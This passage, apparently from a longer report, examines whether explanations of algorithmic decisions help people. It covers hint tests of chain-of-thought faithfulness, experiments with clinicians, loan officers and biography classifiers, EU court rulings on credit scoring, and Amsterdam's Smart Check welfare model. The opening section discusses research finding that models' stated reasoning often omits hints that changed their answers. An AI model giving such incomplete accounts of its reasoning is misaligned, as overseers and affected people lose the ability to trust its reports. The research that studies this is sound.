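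Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. Any short account of a vast calculation omits something, so a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots in cases that had failed the hint test, the answer changed in many of them, so it had depended on the reasoning. They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. One small model's reasoning mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90 percent of the time. Two other models stayed below 50 percent, and more attempts hardly raised the rate when the hint was a label in the question's formatting or a mark beside an option.

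For someone looking for discrimination, an omission can be just as bad as a falsehood, though the two are different faults. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions an applicant's income and defaults, which both affected the result, but leaves out her surname, which also did. The account is true, but it lacks the one fact that would have shown the decision was wrong. The surname might have come up in one of 16 attempts, but that hardly helps her, because the bank will send her only one letter.

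Researchers are trying to train models to give fuller accounts, and they still measure success with planted hints. *CRoS* (October 2026) uses only wrong hints, and only questions that the model had answered correctly without them. It also drops the multiple-choice format, which makes a model less likely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Researchers can find out whether a hint affected a model's answer to an exam question by running the question with and without the hint, so they don't have to trust the model's stated reasoning. A bank could test loan decisions in the same way, by changing only the surname on an application and checking whether the result changes. A different result would reveal a fault that the stated reasons might never have revealed, but the same result would rule out only the direct use of surnames. Likewise, switching every applicant between groups A and B without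 changing their postcodes wouldn't change any of the 2,000 decisions.

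## Do explanations help people judge whether a decision is right?

A faithful explanation may still not help people judge whether a decision is right. To test whether explanations help, researchers show participants a model's recommendations, some right and some wrong, and give only some participants explanations. If explanations help, the participants who get them should accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones.

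Overall accuracy can't show whether explanations help people tell right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives loan officers yes-or-no recommendations and gets 80 out of 100 right. Without explanations, the officers accept 70 percent of both the right and the wrong recommendations, so they decide correctly in 62 cases (56 right recommendations accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected). With explanations, they accept 90 percent of both and decide correctly in 74 cases (72 accepted and 2 rejected). Their accuracy rises by 12 points, but they are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and they accept 18 of the 20 mistakes instead of 14.

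### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased to give bad advice. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the prediction.

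Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that.

| | Change in accuracy | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

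The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, but this may be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Clinicians could have spotted the bias in its heatmaps, which highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. Some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

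Robbins argued that people can judge an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable. That knowledge isn't always enough. These clinicians surely knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but they also had to work out what the colours meant and remember to check them while thinking about a sick patient.

### Suspecting the wrong answers

Heatmaps may just be hard to read. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used explanations that were easy to follow. 600 people recruited online each decided whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. A third of them got no explanation, a third saw highlights on job-related words such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and a third saw highlights on gender-related words such as "husband"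 and "wife". Both sets of highlights showed words that a model had actually relied on, because the researchers had trained two models on different words and picked biographies on which the models agreed.

The recommendations were right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six mistakes fitted a gender stereotype. The models classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1 percent. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer but scored about the same, with 59.5 percent without explanations, 56.9 percent with explanations using job-related words and 58.0 percent with explanations using gendered words. The differences between these three scores were not statistically significant.

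The McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* found that participants overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanations highlighted gendered words. Participants also rated that model as less fair, and those who thought it unfair overrode it more often. But they were no better at picking out its mistakes.

Even so, the extra overrides reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates. Suppose a participant suspects that the model underrates women, so she changes its answers for two women from "teacher" to "professor". One is a professor and the other is a teacher, so she still gets eight biographies right. The share of female professors mistaken for teachers falls from three in four to two in four. No male professors are mistaken for teachers before or after the changes, so the gap between women and men falls from 75 to 50 percentage points.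 The share of female teachers mistaken for professors rises from zero to one in three, while the share for male teachers stays at three in four, so that gap falls from 75 to about 42 points. Her decisions are fairer by this measure, partly because she misclassified a woman whom the model had classified correctly.

When the highlighted words were job-related, people overrode the model least often, and the gaps between men and women grew. Those words looked harmless, but the model that used them made exactly the same mistakes as the other one. As with the bank's postcode rule, people could not infer the pattern of results from the absence of a forbidden ground.

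Participants who disliked the gendered model may still have had good reason. An employer arguably shouldn't sort people by gendered words, even if the results are the same, and the explanation let participants see that the model did so. The explanation helped them judge the model's criteria, but it didn't help them identify which biographies the model had got wrong.

### A readable model and an odd apartment

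*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on whether interpretable models avoid these problems, since people can read them directly. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two facts, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Everyone saw the same total for a given apartment, but only some saw how much each fact added to it.

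Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the researchers put unusual ones at the end, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added a fixed amount for each bathroom, so its estimate for that apartment was much too high. The researchers expected people who could see that fixed amount to notice the error more often.

People who saw the readable two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its good estimates any more closely. People who saw either readable model were worse at correcting large mistakes than people who saw only the final estimate. The result held in a second experiment, with prices closer to the American median.

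The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimate before they saw the model's. The researchers suspected that all the figures on the screen had distracted people from the strange apartments. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual features, and the readable model did harm only among those who didn't see the message.

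These results don't refute Rudin's case for interpretable models in lending and bail. An auditor with enough time could work out from the weights that the model will overprice small apartments with many bathrooms. But an agency can't assume that its caseworkers will notice such errors just because they can read the model.

### When explanations have helped

Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis implying that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. But they also cite an experiment in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found no significant difference between those with explanations and those without.

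Some positive results are hard to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. People who simply agreed with the model more often, like the loan officers in the earlier example, would have produced the same gain.

In other cases, nearly all of the improvement comes from the model's prediction, not the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

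Explanations seem to help when they make a recommendation easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants look for the way out of a maze with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, people who saw the model's proposed route marked on it accepted fewer wrong answers, because tracing a marked route is much quicker than finding one. When the maze was easy, the marking made little difference.

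By that standard, telling a loan applicant that the model counted two defaults is useful, because she knows whether she has defaulted. Telling her that her income added 0.2 to her score is much less useful, because she has nothing to compare that with. Decision subjects know things about their own lives that no reviewer does, so the experiments with clinicians and biographies may understate how much explanations can help them. Those experiments are better evidence about officials who review strangers' cases.

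### Feeling informed and being right

Explanations can make a decision seem fairer without helping people judge whether it is right. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* describes an experiment in which 267 people considered loan decisions. Participants felt more fairly informed when they got an explanation, and thought the procedure fairer when they could contest the decision. Both impressions contributed to how fair they found the decision overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either impression. But the experiment couldn't show whether human reviewers catch mistakes, which a lender would need to know before replacing them with explanations.

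People may also rate moral advice highly without being able to tell whether it is right. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared a language model with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas. Americans rated the advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. They also rated an earlier GPT model's moral justifications above those of a representative sample of Americans.

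A high rating for correctness shows only that readers thought the advice was correct. Jabbour and colleagues could compare the clinicians' answers with the patients' diagnoses, but the dilemmas in an advice column have no agreed answers. Readers may also have responded to clear or warm writing. A language model can write an equally thoughtful letter recommending the opposite, and readers who rated both letters highly would be endorsing conflicting advice.

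Researchers could learn more by adding a deliberate fault to some of the letters. For example, if the person asking for advice mentions a promise to her sister, one version of the reply could overlook it. Lower ratings for that version would give us some reason to take readers' ratings seriously, while equally high ones would mean the ratings are poor evidence of moral quality. None of this shows that GPT-4o's advice was bad or that Appiah's was better.

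If explanations can persuade people without helping them judge, they may mostly serve whoever gives them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, reach a similar conclusion by asking why the law makes officials give reasons. They find four purposes: making officials decide more carefully, helping people challenge decisions, respecting both sides as people who act for reasons, and strengthening officials' authority, because people comply more readily with decisions that come with reasons.

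Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explaining AI decisions to the people affected serves only the last purpose well, by making the decisions look legitimate. A judge who has to write an opinion may discover halfway through that she can't defend the verdict she had in mind. A scoring model produces the same score whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation, so the duty to explain can't make it more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also doubt that machine explanations are what the law usually means by an explanation, or that they can show respect as a person's reasons do. The appearance of legitimacy worries them, especially because language models can write persuasively and companies can manipulate what they tell people.

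The argument about care leaves out the people who build and buy the model. If a bank has to print "your postcode" in thousands of refusal letters, its managers may decide not to use postcodes. The claim about challenging decisions is also too strong, since an applicant who learns that someone else's defaults are on her file has good grounds for appeal. But the experiments support the concern about authority. Explanations made people think the loan process was fairer, while the clinicians' heatmaps and the highlighted words in the biographies did little to help people reject wrong recommendations. An organisation that measures only how fair people find its decisions could miss this failure.

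### Explanations that don't persuade

Parcoursup, the French admissions platform, shows that explanations can also fail to persuade people. It replaced an earlier platform in 2018, after France's highest administrative court objected that lotteries for places on oversubscribed courses had no legal basis. Pupils in their final year of school list their choices without ranking them. University departments assess the applicants, and the platform matches applicants to places using a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The method is designed to produce a stable match, in which no applicant and department would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

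A stable match depends on how each course ranks its applicants. Suppose a law course has one place left and ranks Inès above Malik. A perfect explanation of the matching would show Malik that Inès ranked higher, but he wants to know why she did. Only the law department can tell him, and it may have ranked applicants with its own software or by having staff read their files. Criteria differ between universities and even between departments, and a 2020 parliamentary report noted that applicants found this opaque.

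Tajouri and colleagues use the case to test four models of how someone might explain or justify a decision. The models draw mainly on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, and the fourth also draws on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's work on argument.

| Model | Explaining | Justifying | What happened on Parcoursup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Describe correctly how the algorithm works | Show that it meets scientific standards | Officials described the algorithm to people who wanted advice on where to apply |
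| Norm-oriented | State which norms the designers followed | Show that the result complies with a norm, even one the designers never considered | Officials cited the law to people who believed that good students deserve their first choice |
| Expressive | Report the values that the designers built in | Appeal to values that the recipient shares | Officials valued efficient matching, while families complained of dehumanisation |
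| Communicative | Exchange arguments until the recipient understands | Exchange arguments about whether the decision is legitimate | Applicants wanted a conversation and usually got a standard letter |

The second row shows how much an explanation and a justification can differ. A department could defend its ranking by saying that it produced a good mix of students from different regions, even if nobody had thought about regions at the time. That might be a good normative reason, but the department would be lying if it told Malik that this was why it had rejected him.

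Tajouri and colleagues call a justification strategic when the person giving it chooses reasons the recipient will accept instead of the true ones. Their invented employer did this by claiming to support the local economy, and they think something similar happens in admissions to French master's degrees. They rely on a 2024 book about appeals, written by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, who write that regulations forbid selecting master's students by grades. The director of one law programme told Allouch and Espagno-Abadie that the programme selected by grades anyway. The separate platform for master's admissions then records a rejected applicant's level as "satisfactory" and the successful applicants' level as "excellent". One student with a very respectable record applied for a degree in notarial law. She had done internships in the profession and planned to become a notary, and after her rejection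 she felt that nobody had taken this into account.

If the programme did select by grades, a more persuasive letter would have made things worse for her. She might have accepted that her level was only satisfactory and given up, even though a true account would have given her grounds to appeal.

Tajouri and colleagues think the communicative model is the most promising, especially where the two sides' interests diverge. It also takes the most staff time. A department may get 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, and universities often send replies drafted in advance by their legal and academic staff. Writing 1,000 personal replies at 20 minutes each would take one person more than nine weeks of full-time work.

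### Acceptance as a test

Tajouri and colleagues judge a justification by whether its recipient can endorse the reasons after deliberating. This test is more demanding than asking whether she is satisfied, though how much more demanding depends on what "can endorse" means.

If it means that she actually endorses the reasons after thinking about them, the test will pass some wrong decisions and fail some right ones. The student who believed the letter about her level would have endorsed a decision that, on the director's account, broke the rules. And if 100 excellent students apply for 30 places, the university must turn away 70 of them whatever method it uses. Some of those 70 will go on believing that a good student deserves the course of her choice, whatever arguments they hear. Their refusal to endorse the decision doesn't show that the university should have admitted them, since it had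 no places left.

The test works better if it means that she *would* endorse the reasons if she knew the facts and thought clearly. The misleading letter then fails, because a student who knew about the grades would reject it. But we can no longer test a decision by asking people whether they endorse the reasons. We have to work out what a well-informed person would think of them, and presumably she would endorse them because they were good. In that case the quality of the reasons makes the decision right, and her endorsement is a sign of that quality.

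The test also covers only the people who receive the decision. Suppose a university gives extra points to the children of former students. It could tell rejected applicants that donations from these families fund the library, and some might find this reasonable. The rule might still be unfair to pupils who never applied because they knew nobody who had been to university.

Endorsement still matters as evidence, particularly when people explain why they withhold it. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses an applicant under a rule about recent defaults. She replies that a short illness caused the defaults and that she has paid on time ever since. The bank admits that the rule may not fit her case and agrees to reconsider. In another dialogue, an applicant's debts exceed 45 percent of her income, but she has just got a permanent job with better pay. The bank answers that it must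 apply the same limit to everyone. Both banks give reasons and listen to the applicant's reply, but only the first lets it affect the decision.

The first bank offers what *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) calls "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. The study's 60 workshop participants in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but too rigid for morally complex judgments, and they wanted decisions to leave room for flexibility and compassion. Their wish fits the complaints of the French families, who felt that everyone was hiding behind the algorithm.

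Negotiation can be unfair because some people are much better at it than others. Tajouri and colleagues note that the sense of injustice behind appeals is strongest among good students whose parents have degrees, belong to the upper classes and follow their children's studies closely. If departments gave places to whoever argued best, those families would probably gain most. It would be fairer to let applicants point out errors and missing facts, then apply any exception to everyone in the same position, including those who never complained.

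## How should decision support in public services and business be reviewed?

People can point out an error in a decision only if somebody is required to tell them how the decision was made. Other faults, such as the bank's refusal of most of group B, cannot be seen in one person's file, so somebody also has to examine the system as a whole. European law treats these two tasks separately. The GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act give people rights to an explanation, while Articles 5 and 27 of the AI Act govern whether an organisation may use a system and what it must examine first.

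### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15 she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

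Tajouri and colleagues point out that these rules cover only fully automated decisions, which they consider rare. An organisation might therefore hope to avoid the rules by having an employee sign each decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the German credit agency SCHUFA relied on a similar division of labour. A lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

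The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's production of a score was itself an automated decision, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The judges read the Article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects, so SCHUFA could produce such scores only under one of the exceptions.

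They also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would have been unable to get an explanation of the score from either SCHUFA or the bank, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and banks generally don't know how the agency calculates the score.

The ruling depends on what happens in practice, so an employee's signature is little proof that a person made the decision. But an employee who usually agrees with the scores may still be reviewing them carefully, since a careful reviewer would agree with most accurate scores. An auditor could get better evidence by testing employees with invented files. Suppose a bank's loan officers each handle 240 files in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and overturn 1 percent of the scores. The auditor slips in 100 invented files whose scores contradict the facts in them. Either result would be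 compatible with the 1 percent overturn rate, but following 95 of those scores would show that the officers defer to them, while rejecting 80 would show that they exercise judgment.

### What the explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a person may learn about such a score. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to give her more information or at least a proper reason for refusing. The agency sent nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined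 to enforce the ruling.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the process used. If the refusal was based on a different score from the one the agency sent to CK, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the score used for the refusal.

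The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Sending the customer a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In their view, the explanation is mainly meant to let her give her point of view and contest the decision.

A counterfactual could serve that purpose and still leave open the main question of whether the decision was lawful. An expert appointed by the Viennese court gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind the score. Suppose CK learned that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract. That explanation would be clear and faithful, and it would give her good evidence for her claim, but she would have to look to equality law to find out whether the company was allowed to count her sex.

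The expert thought that CK should also get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, because otherwise she couldn't check whether the explanation was true. The agency objected that this would reveal trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country can't simply refuse access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law generally did. This seems sensible, since CK needs an explanation she can understand, and an authority with its own experts can check it against the formula.

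### Prohibited uses and impact assessments

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system, so an organisation can't avoid the duty to explain by having an official make the final decision. High-risk uses include assessing credit, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. The Article entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*).

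Article 5 prohibits some uses outright. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treats them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. Suppose a welfare office scores people and cuts their benefits because they returned library books late. The practice would be unlawful even if the office accurately explained each person's score and how to improve it, because Article 5 makes no exception for well-explained scores.

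Article 5 also prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Benefit fraud is a crime, so a city that wants to predict it from people's characteristics has to consider this ban, whereas a city looking for mistakes in application forms probably faces less legal risk. The reviewer therefore has to know what the score is for before applying the law to it.

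Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and how it might harm those groups. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if things go wrong, including how they will handle complaints. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even though software for selecting job applicants is high-risk.

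The assessment doesn't have to include a comparison with other ways of doing the job. A welfare office could complete every part of it for a scoring system even if a clearer application form would have prevented most of the errors.

The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit, hiring and benefits, and so to the assessments under Article 27. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

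It is less clear when Article 86 will start to help anyone. The article is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, but it covers only decisions that rely on a high-risk system. For now, an applicant's clearest right to an explanation comes from the GDPR.

Douglas would go further than these laws. He distrusts post-hoc explanations and wants to limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models. He also argues that nobody should automate decisions that depend on predicting what people will choose to do, such as whether they will repay a car loan. Amsterdam's trial of an interpretable model on welfare applicants supports this second proposal better than the first.

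### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would eventually replace caseworkers in selecting which applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors.

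MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. They describe the experiment in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each characteristic and adds up the results. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, her earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It was open enough that the journalists could make up an applicant and see how it would assess her.

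Amsterdam tested an early version of its welfare fraud algorithm on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four ways of comparing that version's results for Dutch and other nationals.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
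| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three comparisons favour Dutch applicants and the last favours the others. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that no group would be needlessly investigated more often than another.

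That was a moral choice, and people could reasonably have made a different one. The figures imply that 53.0 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40.3 percent of the others needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of each group, the risk to someone who needed no investigation would have been

$$\frac{13.7}{53.0} = 26\% \quad \text{for Dutch applicants and} \quad \frac{13.7}{40.3} = 34\% \quad \text{for the others}$$

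so a foreign applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been worse off than a Dutch one. Even the 53.0 and 40.3 percent depend on investigators' opinions about which files deserved investigation, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

The early version was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. In response, the developers retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases of non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more weight to cases of those who hadn't. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the difference. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap widened between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other people.

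To its credit, the city ran the same tests on its caseworkers. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, a bias that might have gone unnoticed without the software project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some characteristics from the model, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council also thought it disproportionate, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. For example, if 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent and a model catches 24 of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the others, 97 of the 121 applicants it flags, or about four in five, have committed no fraud. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people with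 debts if nobody catches them early.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, questioned whether officials may use data about people's past to judge what they will do. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, complained that the council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was supposed to start. These objections concern purpose, alternatives and authority, and people could raise them without seeing the model.

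The city went ahead with a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men, roughly the opposite of the early version's bias.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

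Some of the 22 percent gap between women and men may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 150 people, that gap would mean about 82 women and 68 men, which could easily happen without bias. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. If they didn't, as Lighthouse Reports maintains, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

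Even so, the city had good reason to stop. It had to show that the system was fair and useful before imposing it on people who depended on welfare, and the project's manager conceded that he couldn't say for certain that it wasn't discriminating. According to openresearch.amsterdam, an adviser who had followed the project recommended ending it because it risked automating unequal treatment, and the city hadn't shown that the risk was worth taking. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

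The explanation of the model listed the 15 characteristics it used and showed how each one affected the score, so the Participation Council and others could argue about particular characteristics. But people discovered the early bias against foreign applicants, the caseworkers' own bias and the pilot's disappointing results by comparing decisions with outcomes for each group. The curves for assets and addresses were equally easy to read whether the model was biased against foreign or Dutch applicants.

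Stopping the model also left the assessment unfinished. Amsterdam went back to relying on the caseworkers whose bias it had just measured, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

### Was Smart Check making decisions?

*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, states that Smart Check involved no automated decision-making. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second officer investigated it, and an employee of another department decided on the benefit.

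This is a stronger safeguard than a signature at the end, but the Court of Justice's reasoning about SCHUFA's scores could still apply to the first step. An investigation can delay payments that people urgently need, so the flag might matter a great deal even if the applicant eventually gets her benefit. Whether the officer's check made a difference depends on how many flags he dismissed. He was deciding whom to investigate if he dismissed half of them, but not if he dismissed almost none, because then nearly everyone the model flagged was investigated.

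### Building justification into the review

Several researchers want organisations to justify their systems routinely, so that people don't have to work out the reasons themselves. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue in *Beyond Explainability* (2022) that systems for high-stakes decisions should be justifiable and contestable. In their account, people justify a decision by trying to show that it is good and contest it by trying to show that it is bad. Either way, they need a norm that is independent of the system and evidence about whether the decision complies with it.

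Suppose a welfare office flags a woman for a check because of her savings, and she contests this by citing the legal limit and producing a bank statement that shows she is below it. The office then has to show that her savings are over the limit or that some other norm supports the check. It can't defend itself by describing the weight its model gives to savings, because that weight is part of what she is challenging. This process is fairer as long as people can also challenge the norm. Under Robodebt, a recipient who could dispute only whether her income had been averaged correctly would have lost, because the problem was the use of averaging itself.

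In *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021), Michele Loi and colleagues propose that an organisation publish the goal of its system, how it made that goal measurable, and evidence of how well the system achieves it. They argue that if the goal and the degree of success are justifiable and the organisation applies the system consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including those that follow from unavoidable errors. That argument might satisfy someone whose honest application happens to look suspicious, but it shouldn't satisfy someone whose file contains another person's bank account, because the organisation could have avoided that error.

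Amsterdam came close to design publicity by putting Smart Check in the public register. The entry gives the purpose, the data and the impact assessments. In it, the city also claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process, selects applications better than staff do, and leads to fewer needless investigations. The city made these claims before the pilot, which contradicted the last two and cast doubt on the first. It marked the system as out of use and updated the entry in September 2025, but left the claims in. Published justifications are useful only if somebody is required to correct them when the evidence changes.

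In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that the justifications given to affected people should be normative (stating goals and values), argumentative (giving more than one point of view), challengeable (inviting disagreement), and relational (suited to the person who receives them). Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One sheet in the example gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles the agency said it had followed, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the agency did follow them.

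The additional sheet may be the most valuable, because an agency can easily list admirable principles. Kolářová and Schmude also hope that justifications will make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. The experiments on loan decisions suggest that this could happen whether or not the decisions are good. But Kolářová and Schmude firmly reject leaving the checking to individuals. They compare this to cookie notices, which made people responsible for their privacy without giving them a simple way to exercise that responsibility, so many people click them away.

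### An ordered review of a welfare-risk score

Suppose a city gets 10,000 welfare applications a year and wants to use a score to choose 800 of them for investigation. Its reviewers should start with questions that could rule out the score, and review the letter explaining the decision to the applicant last. Otherwise the city may spend a year improving its explanations of a score it shouldn't use.

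**Purpose.** The city should state in writing what problem the plan is meant to solve, how large the problem is, which law allows the plan, and who approved it. Reviewers need figures on overpayments and their causes, and advice on whether Article 5 prohibits the plan. They should also hear from benefit recipients while the city can still drop the plan. An explanation of the model helps here only by showing what the model has learned to predict. If officials say they are looking for fraud but the training labels record which files earlier investigators found suspicious, the score doesn't measure fraud.

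**Permitted criteria.** Reviewers should decide which facts may count before they see how well each one predicts errors. They need the relevant law, a reason for each criterion, and evidence that it bears on entitlement. German law on credit scoring, for example, requires the data to be demonstrably relevant and forbids scores based only on addresses, although the court in OQ's case doubted whether the German rules were compatible with the GDPR.

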